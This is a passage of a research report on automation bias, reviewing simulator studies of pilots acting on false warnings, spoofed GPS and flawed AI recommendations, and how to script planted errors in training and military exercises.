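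It is unclear how much of this training should concern startle. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots with stronger startle responses were slower on a secondary listening task, so the reflex seems to take attention away from other work. Hancock and colleagues nevertheless advise against building training around startle, because its observed effect in operations appears small. Scriptwriters would benefit more from knowing which events pilots least expect, which *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) set out to identify.

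Pilots who have learned a routine may still not use it. In one airline's recurrent training, 38 pilots watched a video about a routine that involved looking slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Only about 18 per cent then used it in a scenario designed to give them the chance. *Recovery from startle and surprise*, a survey of 239 airline pilots who could use a similar routine on real flights, found that they thought it reduced stress and left them better prepared. One reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly.

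## False fire warnings, false sensor readings and false GPS positions in the simulator

The drifting airspeed reading in the Delft experiment was a side test in a study about engines and rudders. Other simulator tests have focused on false information. In these tests, the display falsely indicates an engine fire or an imminent stall, or shows the aircraft in the wrong position, and the pilot can cause real trouble by acting on it.

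### A fire message without a fire

In studies published in 1998 and 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues showed professional pilots a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. They worked in a part-task simulator, which reproduces some of the work of a cockpit but not the whole aircraft.

The pilots had the relevant knowledge. According to Aviation Today, they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Teaching them that rule again would probably have achieved little.

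Many of the pilots also misremembered what they had seen. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that pilots "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire, none of which had been present, and cited them to justify the shutdown. She calls this *phantom memory* and thinks experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see.

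This makes a debriefing an unreliable way to find out whether a crew checked a doubtful message. A pilot may sincerely report a check that never happened, or say that a gauge confirmed the message when it read normal. The instructor therefore needs a record made during the flight, such as a log of which display pages the pilot opened or where the pilot looked.

On the questionnaire afterwards, the pilots judged that shutting down the engine on the message alone was the less safe choice. One could still defend the shutdowns on the grounds that a real fire is dangerous and a pilot who waits for confirmation may wait too long, but only if the pilots' later judgement was wrong.

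The type of checklist may also affect how readily pilots act. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose checklists sensed the state of the aircraft automatically.

Mosier explains such errors by how cockpits have changed. Early pilots judged height and position by looking outside. Modern airline pilots often can't, so they have to judge whether the displays agree with each other and with what should be happening. She calls this agreement *coherence*. She argues that establishing it takes deliberate analysis, but that the pictorial displays encourage pilots to take in the situation at a glance.

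A pilot who only glances at a display can miss a small but decisive detail. Mosier gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed into mountains near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the guidance system was in a mode where the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings look very similar on the panel.

Mosier describes a 2007 experiment of hers in which pilots with conflicting indicators double-checked more information and took longer to reach a diagnosis. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed the problem less accurately. A fire message calls for quick action, which may partly explain why the pilots in the earlier trials acted on it. A test that gives crews plenty of time could make their scrutiny look better than it would be on a busy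 flight.

### A second crew member, and a warning about the bias

Airliners carry two pilots, but the pilot study could not show how much the second helps catch what the first misses. Skitka explains in her NASA report that the study used only two-person crews, with no solo pilots for comparison. She concluded only that automation bias remains a problem in crews of two.

Skitka made the missing comparison with 144 students, who flew the desktop simulation from her earlier experiment, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the gauges and worked through two-digit multiplication problems. The automated aid again stayed silent on six events and gave six wrong directives. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students working alone.

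This result may not apply to airline crews, who have practised dividing the work and questioning each other. The arithmetic also gave the second student a reason to look away from the gauges. Still, a real co-pilot has other work too, so simply having a second person in the cockpit seems a weak safeguard against a wrong message.

The same experiment compared three ways of preparing people for an imperfect aid. Skitka gave one group the ordinary instructions, which said they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and they followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. She told a second group that they must check every directive, and they followed 3.31. She told the third group the same, but first explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and described the two kinds of error this causes. They followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other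 groups.

Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive, and it made no difference. A label on every message doesn't help people tell which messages deserve attention, so they may soon stop reading it.

The explanation of the bias did not reduce omission errors. It may also have worked partly by leading the students to expect wrong directives within the hour, a problem that announced failures share. Skitka did not report whether the warned students rejected more of the correct directives. A short warning is easy for any organisation to try, but someone would need to measure its effect weeks later, on good advice as well as bad.

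Feeling responsible may lead people to check automation more. Mosier reports that in the 1998 study, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. These findings are correlations. Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is accountable would not change much.

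### What later reviews concluded

The fire studies are more than twenty years old and used a simple alerting system, but later reviews support their general conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists aviation among the settings where people have made both omission and commission errors. It also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

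The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a narrower review, gives a reason to doubt some of the newer evidence. It covers experiments in which an AI system gives people an explanation along with its output. Nine of them found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it.

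The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. That explanation fits Skitka's students, who took part for course credit, better than the pilots, who were professionals using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Nearly all the pilots still acted on the false message, but they were flying a partial simulation with nobody's life at stake. The trials are good evidence that experts can make this error even when the contrary evidence is in front of them, but they are a poor guide to how often airline crews make it.

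### The missing sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX tests

Manufacturers also use simulators to decide how dangerous a possible fault is. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

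A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down during a normal flight. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the hazard.

Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activation with pilots in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response whatever the cause, so the testers did not simulate a failed sensor.

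On the accident flights, the failed sensor also caused other false or confusing indications, and the pilots had to interpret them all at once.

| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted nose-down trim and heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes, on the captain's side |
| Alert that the two airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
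| Alert that the two altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| General caution alert | No | Yes, on the Ethiopian flight |

The shaking column was particularly confusing because pilots learn to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose. The wing was not close to stalling, and the automatic trim was already forcing the nose down. A pilot who believed the warning had a reason to lower it further, which was the wrong response.

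Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the heavy control forces and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand. On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

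Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not only the MAX, and FAA guidance stated that the pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce such forces. Testing the stabiliser's movement without its cause can represent every fault that moves the stabiliser in the same way, but only if the fault causes no other symptoms that change how pilots interpret the situation.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches, turned the trim back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on with manual trim. Pilots could survive the fault, but even this crew did not respond immediately, as Boeing had assumed pilots would.

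On the next flight, the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. This was a sensible way to check instruments that disagreed, but it did not show the crew what was pushing the nose down. MCAS activated more than twenty times over the last six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few.

After that accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described the repeated nose-down movements that a false sensor reading could cause and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, somebody appears from the flight data to have turned the switches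 back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA went beyond repairing MCAS. The NTSB wanted Boeing, and the makers of other airliners certified in the United States, to reconsider every assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany the fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules, and to set standards for cockpit tools that show a crew which action matters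 most. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that designers had no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular system.

According to HeraldNet's *Safety board Boeing should reconsider pilots response time*, the FAA said it would review the recommendations as it continued to evaluate changes to the MAX, and Boeing said it would work with the FAA. Boeing had already developed a software update that added protections to MCAS. HeraldNet also reported a suggestion that manufacturers test regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots, who may recognise a fault sooner than most pilots who will fly the aircraft.

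A scriptwriter can make the same mistake as Boeing's testers by injecting a symptom without its cause. Suppose a staff exercise tests a planning system that has received a false enemy position. If the controllers change only the final recommendation, the map will still show the enemy in the right place, and an officer can catch the error by checking the map. In the real system, a false position would corrupt the map too. The simulation is more realistic if the controllers introduce the error at its source and let it spread to every display that uses that data.

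### Noticing a false reading and explaining it

The Lion Air pilots knew something was wrong long before the crash, but they did not identify it. Steve Casner, who also led the 747 study of expected and unexpected emergencies, found a similar problem under less extreme conditions in an experiment described in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while testers varied the automation and introduced simple failures of the airspeed, altitude and heading instruments. The pilots were fairly good at noticing the problems but poor at troubleshooting them. Casner said that training did not really teach pilots how to plan an investigation.

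An evaluator should record separately whether a crew doubts a reading, works out what is wrong, and responds safely, because a crew can respond safely without the right explanation. If two airspeed indicators disagree, the pilots can fly by pitch and engine power while they look for the fault. An officer can reject an AI system's plan because its fuel figures look impossible, without knowing whether the data or the software caused the error.

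### GPS spoofing and thirty student pilots

GPS spoofing means transmitting false signals that imitate those of navigation satellites, so that a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. Attacks affecting aircraft have increased in recent years. A well-executed attack may not trigger an alarm, so the pilots have to notice for themselves that the displayed position, heading or arrival time does not fit the rest of the flight.

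Durieux, Taylor and colleagues tested thirty student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida for *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025). Seven were beginners without a licence, fourteen held a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. All of them saw the three flight plans before flying a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft.

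On a flight from Naples to Page Field in Fort Myers, the researchers falsified the distance, time and course on the primary display. A pilot who followed the false course would arrive at a different airport to the south. In the next scenario, an approach to Tampa in weather that hid the ground, the false course led to the left-hand runway instead of the right-hand one, and the displayed speed was too high. In the last scenario, the displayed speed fell to zero shortly after takeoff from Daytona Beach. The researchers expected some pilots to conclude that the engine had failed, although the pilots could check that it was running normally.

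The speed errors make it doubtful that the last two scenarios imitate spoofing realistically. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so false satellite signals would not ordinarily send the reading to zero. The scenarios are still useful for testing how pilots handle false instrument readings.

The researchers measured how long each pilot took to respond and used a stopwatch to estimate how long the pilot looked at each group of instruments. They classed each flight as a "success" if the pilot interpreted the situation correctly or was not deceived, a "failure" if the false data misled the pilot, and a "danger" if the pilot lost control badly enough to risk, for example, a stall.

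More experienced pilots had significantly better outcomes. The most experienced group responded after 42 seconds on average, the middle group after 47 and the beginners after 52. Durieux and colleagues call this difference in times highly significant, but it needs confirmation because the statistical cut-off they quote, 7.71, is for comparing six values in two groups, and the study had thirty pilots in three groups.

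The researchers do not give the number of successes in each scenario, so the study provides no detection rate. A success also does not prove that the pilot noticed anything wrong. The simulator could not falsify the moving map on the second screen, which continued to show the aircraft's true position and track. On the flight to Fort Myers, a pilot who navigated by the map would stay on course and count as a success without suspecting the GPS. A real attack could corrupt the map too. The researchers acknowledge that the accurate map influenced the pilots' decisions and reduced the number of errors.

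All the pilots, whatever their experience, seemed at first to blame a failure of the radio or navigation instruments. Apparently none thought of spoofing straight away, even though a questionnaire before the flights had asked how well they understood the risks of GPS. The more experienced pilots were more likely to use the radio when unsure. On a real flight this might have solved the problem, since a controller with independent radar could see that the aircraft was off course. The researchers had left air traffic control out of the simulation, so using the radio, which may be the best response, counted for little in the experiment.

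Durieux and colleagues also looked for signs of biased thinking. They concluded that experienced pilots relied less than beginners on their first assumption and on a single instrument, but were just as prone to look for evidence that supported their first explanation. This part of the study is weak because a single analyst coded each behaviour as present or absent, with no second coder to check the judgements and no validated definition of each bias. Trained airline evaluators disagree widely about the same video, so another analyst might well have coded these pilots differently. The researchers treat the results as ideas for further study.

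The findings on experience are hard to reconcile with Mosier's view that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect. Experience might help pilots scan the instruments and control the aircraft while still leaving them open to a false but familiar explanation. The student results cannot settle this, because even the most advanced students had far less experience than the airline pilots in the fire studies.

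Some students also flew in ways that would have been seriously dangerous in a real Cessna, and the researchers think the low stakes may explain why the pilots reported a fairly low workload. But the students had no alarms, backup navigation or controller, which made their task harder than on many real flights.

### Training for GPS interference

The FAA published guidance in 2024 on recognising and mitigating GPS disruptions, but Durieux and colleagues started from the view that pilot training lacked practical exercises on spoofing. They recommend dedicated training modules, better preparation before flights and more practice with navigation that does not need GPS. One such method is inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its measured movements. The crew can use this as an independent check on the GPS position, unless the aircraft's computer has already used false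 GPS data to correct the inertial position.

A simulator's ability to support such training depends on how much of the aircraft's navigation it can falsify at once. If the instructor can only switch GPS off, the crew practises for jamming, where the loss of signal is usually obvious, but not for a false position that looks valid. If the instructor can falsify one screen but not the map beside it, as at Embry-Riddle, crews may learn to trust the map, which in a real attack could show the same false position.

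## Pilots given flawed AI recommendations

A false fire message gives a pilot wrong information, but newer cockpit assistants also suggest what to do, such as where to land when the destination airport closes. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave pilots a suggestion that left out an important factor and recorded which pilots thought of that factor.

Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines took part. Each sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, next to a tablet that showed the surrounding airports on a map and in a table. The table listed each airport's runway, weather, flying time and the fuel left on arrival. In each of three scenarios, the pilot had to choose an airport for a *diversion*, a landing somewhere other than the planned destination. The pilots thought aloud as they chose, so the researchers had a record of at least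 some of their reasoning, which airline evaluators usually have to infer from behaviour.

### Four versions of one assistant

Eight pilots used each version of the assistant. The simplest version had no AI and showed only the map and the table once an emergency began. Another version ranked the airports and recommended up to three of them. It also coloured table entries yellow where an airport barely met a criterion and red where it failed one.

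The version called *continuous support* used the same colours to give hints rather than recommendations. Pilots could also consult it during normal flight and so keep a backup airport in mind before anything went wrong. Once the pilot entered the type of emergency, the hints changed to suit it. For example, a crosswind of 16 knots might be highlighted only after an engine failure. The remaining version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

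Zhang and colleagues expected that a recommendation would make pilots reason backward, starting from the proposed answer and looking for objections to it. Many airlines train pilots to reason forward. Under the FOR-DEC method, pilots collect the facts, list the options, and weigh the risks and benefits before they decide. The researchers designed the hints to support those early steps.

Every pilot flew the scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, and the assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers intended this as good advice so that pilots would begin by trusting the system. All sixteen pilots who received the recommendation followed it, giving a false-rejection rate of zero, but fourteen of the sixteen pilots without a recommendation chose the same airport.

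### Hamburg closes

The flawed recommendation came in the last scenario, a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The assistant recommended Hanover, which is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections for passengers. It did not account for traffic, although other flights bound for Hamburg would also have to divert. In the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover filled up.

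Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig were workable choices, but the researchers gave them slightly worse weather so that Hanover would look better at first glance. They had discussed the scenario beforehand with a focus group of four other pilots, who brought up the traffic at Hanover unprompted, so it was reasonable to expect the pilots in the main study to think of it.

If a pilot proposed asking air traffic control about traffic, or guessed that Hanover would still have room, the researchers replied that the airport was already running out of capacity. They counted a pilot as over-relying on the assistant only if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic at all.

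| Version of the assistant (8 pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Chose another airport for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Seven of the eight pilots without AI went to Berlin, but none of the eight with recommendations alone did. The assistant had left Berlin off its list because of the weather. Haste doesn't explain these choices, since nothing in the scenario was urgent and the four groups took about equally long to decide. Several of the pilots with recommendations compared airports in detail but still left out the one factor missing from the table.

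The last column of the table shows why avoiding bad advice is different from noticing what is wrong with it. Three pilots, none of whom saw recommendations, preferred Berlin for reasons such as its distance and never discussed Hanover in depth. They might have thought of the traffic if they had discussed it more. Five of the eight pilots without AI raised the problem, compared with two of the eight with recommendations. This gap is in the same direction, but chance could easily explain it.

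### How strong the result is

Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the plain one using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. In the comparison for recommendations, seven of the sixteen pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic, six in the recommendation group and one in the other group. If the assistant made no difference, these seven would have done so with either version. There are 11,440 ways to choose seven pilots from sixteen. In 224 of them, six of the seven are in the recommendation group and one is in the other group (28 × 8), and in another 8, all seven are in the recommendation group. The probability of at least six being in the recommendation group is therefore 232 ÷ 11,440, or about 0.02.

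The test is one-sided because the researchers had predicted that AI would increase over-reliance and counted only results in that direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04.

The researchers also report that over-reliance was six times as common with recommendations (6/8 against 1/8), a *relative risk* of 6. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18. This includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the interval seems to contradict the test.

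The difference arises because the two-sided interval relies on a normal approximation to the logarithm of the relative risk, while Fisher's test counts the possible arrangements exactly. The standard error of that logarithm is √(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8), or about 0.96. Almost all of it comes from the term 1/1, which represents the single pilot without AI who chose Hanover. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and subtracting 1.96 × 0.96 gives a lower limit just below zero, or a relative risk just below 1.

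The evidence that recommendations increased over-reliance is therefore fairly good but fragile, and the size of the increase is almost unknown. If one more pilot without AI had flown to Hanover, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.07, above the 0.05 threshold. A strict correction for the researchers' three comparisons with the plain version would also lower that threshold to about 0.017, which the result narrowly misses.

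### Hints can mislead too

The increases for hints alone (p = 0.14) and for hints with recommendations (p = 0.28) were not statistically significant. The AI versions did not differ clearly from one another either. The same one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for six of eight against three of eight, so the results do not show that hints are safer than recommendations.

Half of the pilots with hints alone went to Hanover although nothing on the screen recommended it. The display's colours may have influenced them. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking rated "medium to good", and the assistant marked this in red. Pilots without AI either said this wasn't critical or didn't mention it. Many pilots with the AI versions also considered it harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One said she had looked at Hanover partly because red "doesn't look so good". Controllers who script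 wrong advice could also test misplaced emphasis, in which every entry is accurate but the display makes the better option look worse.

The hints did seem to help in the middle scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with hints could work out in advance where to land in an emergency. Six of the eight who had both hints and recommendations used the recommendation to confirm their own plan, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone. The group with both also decided 82 seconds faster on average, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

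Preparation helped less when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, and they now needed a convenient airport near Hamburg. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hints encourage independent reasoning, but that an interruption or an unexpected kind of problem can undo the benefit.

Several pilots proposed showing recommendations only after the pilot had reached a decision. A captain compared this to withholding his own opinion until the first officer has spoken, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree. Results from the Hamburg scenario fit this idea. Of the eight pilots given only recommendations, three set them aside and thought independently, including the two who raised the traffic. But these pilots chose to work that way, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found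 that making people decide first reduces over-reliance, but that people like such a system less.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots found AI recommendations helpful or wanted them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which the version without AI also provided.

### What the pilots knew, and what a control group added

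Before the flights, the researchers told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to think of anything they would consider on a real flight. Traffic was not in the table, so the six pilots who followed the recommendation to Hanover could have worked out that it did not account for traffic. A general warning about what a system leaves out apparently does little to make people ask what is missing in a particular case. The word "Verify" on every message was similarly ineffective with Skitka's students.

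More specific information might work better. Seventeen pilots wanted to know what the figures included. One question was whether the runway stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. If it did not, such a failure could send an aircraft off the end of the runway. Airline pilots who used the same assistant for months might learn what it leaves out, but they might also stop asking.

The researchers called the assistant an AI, but its recommendations came from a formula they had tuned by hand. It gave each airport a score for every criterion, penalised shortfalls more than it rewarded surpluses, and added the weighted scores together. The error was easy to plant because a formula with no term for traffic will always ignore it. Zhang and colleagues argue that because the formula had so many criteria, pilots would find it as hard to understand as a trained model. That seems fair for a ranked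 list, but a language model can also argue for its choice and answer objections. The trial did not test how pilots would respond to that, and it can't show how often a real AI system would make such errors.

The heart-attack scenario shows why a planted error needs a control group. The assistant recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected many pilots to disagree, because the focus group had preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. All 24 pilots with an AI version chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight pilots without AI. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like complete deference to the AI. Fourteen pilots across the groups said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger needed a hospital.

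Even Hanover was not a plainly wrong answer, since pilots who asked what the airline wanted were told it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. The pilots also stopped once they had announced a decision, whereas on a real flight a controller would probably have told them about the congestion while they could still go elsewhere. The trial measured whether pilots thought of traffic, not whether they would have landed safely. They also flew alone, without a colleague who might have mentioned the traffic.

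Scriptwriters must also decide how often the adviser should be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in time-critical medical care, gave each of its 35 participants nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. Its designers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. They placed the errors in borderline cases to keep them realistic. Accepting wrong advice may be defensible in such cases, and the Casablanca result suggests first testing the cases on people who receive no advice.

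### A language model's own mistake

In the Hamburg trial, the researchers knew in advance what the assistant would get wrong. In *A Pilot Study*, a 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a software company, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues let a real language model answer pilots' questions, and it made an error that nobody had planned.

Twenty-three volunteer pilots made two simulated flights based on real accidents. They flew a Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, from Telluride in the mountains of Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C and loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight, so it could barely climb. On the first flight, the engine was also losing power. The only sign was the engine-speed gauge, which showed 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots could pass only by abandoning the takeoff.

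The engine worked normally on the second flight, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon. The safer choice was to take off in the opposite direction with the wing flaps up, then climb gently to 14,500 feet to clear the mountains. Pilots had two attempts.

One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, by voice or text. The model could search the aircraft's manuals, runway information and flying videos. The other group had a system called LISA, which the researchers had built from past accident reports. LISA read the flight data from the simulator and gave short warnings without being asked.

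| Outcome | Language model (11 pilots) | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the takeoff with the weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed safely above the mountains | 36% | 100% |

Arnold and colleagues do not state how many pilots had LISA. Subtracting the eleven who had the language model leaves twelve, but 80 per cent of twelve is not a whole number. Some volunteers may have declined to fly, as the rules allowed, and the paper reports only those who flew.

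The large gap mostly reflects what the two systems were built to do. A pilot who didn't notice the low engine speed had no reason to ask the language model about it, while LISA could detect it and alert the pilot. LISA also warned pilots about the dangerous runway and reminded them to set the flaps. The flights re-created the kind of accident LISA was designed to prevent. Because nobody flew without an assistant, the trial can't show whether pilots did better or worse with the language model than they would have with no help.

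LISA's results also don't show that pilots scrutinized its advice well, because the advice was correct. Testing scrutiny would require some flights on which LISA gave wrong advice.

Nine of the eleven pilots in the language model group stopped using the model after the first flight. The other two consulted it on the second flight, and it gave them the wrong flap setting for takeoff. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and the model applied this rule to the Beech G36, whose handbook called for flaps up in those conditions. Most of the pilots had also assumed the rule held. The extended flaps reduced the aircraft's performance, and both pilots lost control and hit the ground.

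Arnold and colleagues say that the model led directly to these crashes. The bad advice probably contributed, but some or all of the seven pilots who failed the second flight might have used the wrong setting without any advice. The group had eleven pilots, and if the two who consulted the model were among the seven who failed, five of the nine who didn't consult it also failed.

The crashes still illustrate an error that is particularly hard to catch. A pilot who was unsure about the flaps asked for a second opinion, which rested on the same misconception as the first. Scriptwriters inventing errors might not think of such an error. But spontaneous errors reach few people, and only two pilots received this one, too few to estimate a detection rate. Researchers could save the model's wrong answer and give it to every pilot in a later trial except a comparison group, which would get a correct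 answer.

Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how often a cockpit assistant would make such mistakes today. This type of mistake still occurs, though. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found deviations where general knowledge conflicted with the requirements of a particular aircraft. It also found that agents left out steps when they repeated a task. No human pilots took part, so the test does not measure how well people scrutinize the advice.

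### Trials that may not have included wrong advice

Larger organisations have since tested assistants with professional pilots, but their published accounts don't mention deliberately wrong advice. An announcement by the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) describes a trial of AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. In September and October 2025, 21 commercial pilots went through three flight situations in a cockpit simulator, each once with the assistant and once without. AIR-DA helped them follow air traffic control clearances while taxiing, make decisions in cruise and prepare for landing.

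The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, recorded their decisions, and measured their workload and situational awareness. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes the same design and reports that the team was still evaluating the data. CORDIS has also listed validation reports among the outputs of the wider project, which includes assistants for controllers and airport operators.

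The eye-tracking data could help test scrutiny by showing whether a pilot looked at another source before accepting a suggestion. The researchers could, for example, give AIR-DA a faulty taxi clearance like the one at Memphis in NASA's study, and see whether a clear display of the route makes pilots less likely to check it. But they would have to change the design, because each pilot flies the same situation twice.

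Researchers at Stanford University developed a similar assistant for emergencies. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that combined a language model with live data from a flight simulator, weather information and the aircraft's documents. Cassidy Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that the team later worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. After work in a full-motion simulator, 24 of the school's pilots flew a real Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it.

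The researchers wanted to know how the model affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing failures, and were still analysing the results when Beach wrote. They had tried to reduce the model's invented answers so that pilots could trust it. This is sensible preparation for use, but it leaves fewer errors for pilots to catch. Planting wrong advice would also be harder to justify in a real aircraft than in the simulator.

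The US Air Force planted errors in an earlier simulator study of fighter pilots and drones, led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that thirteen experienced pilots each flew six scenarios with four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone behaved unreliably. The pilots had to report any odd behaviour and choose a drone to strike a ground target.

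The drones behaved incorrectly but gave no recommendations. The pilots also knew that watching for errors was part of the task, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed an unreliable drone unprompted. The study was about how such errors affect trust afterwards. Laboratory studies had found a *pull-down effect*, in which one faulty machine makes people trust the reliable ones less. The fighter pilots showed no significant pull-down effect, although dealing with the unreliable drone increased their workload.

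This result slightly eases the worry that planted errors will teach people to distrust all advice, since experienced pilots could apparently lower their trust in one drone without losing trust in the others. But the study had only thirteen pilots, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons said other researchers needed to replicate it. Telling a bad drone from three good ones may also be easier than judging a single assistant that is usually right, because the pilot can compare the drones.

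## How a military staff exercise is scripted and controlled

Each pilot in the Hamburg diversion trial worked alone at a desk, whereas hundreds of people can take part in one exercise at a US combatant command, which directs operations in a region such as the Pacific or runs a function such as transport. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported in 2020 that a large exercise typically cost $8 million to $18 million to plan and run. Commands settle most of the script well in advance, and anyone who wants to plant false information has to fit it around the exercise's other purposes.

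### From the first conference to the final report

A joint command-post exercise, which involves more than one armed service, has five stages: design, planning, preparation, execution and evaluation. The US military calls this sequence the *joint event life cycle*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Training Manual for the Armed Forces of the United States* (2012) covers both the life cycle and the master scenario events list (MSEL). It lets the host command decide how to plan and run an exercise, so job titles and approval rules vary, but the work usually goes roughly as follows.

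In the design stage, the command picks the wartime tasks it wants to practise, the people who will take part and the scenario. A test of scrutiny needs to be among the objectives set at this stage, because the scriptwriters will work from them. Assessors who arrive later have to work their events into a finished plan. In 2004, DOT&E described assessors joining every planning conference so that simulated hacking would be more likely to fit the rest of the exercise.

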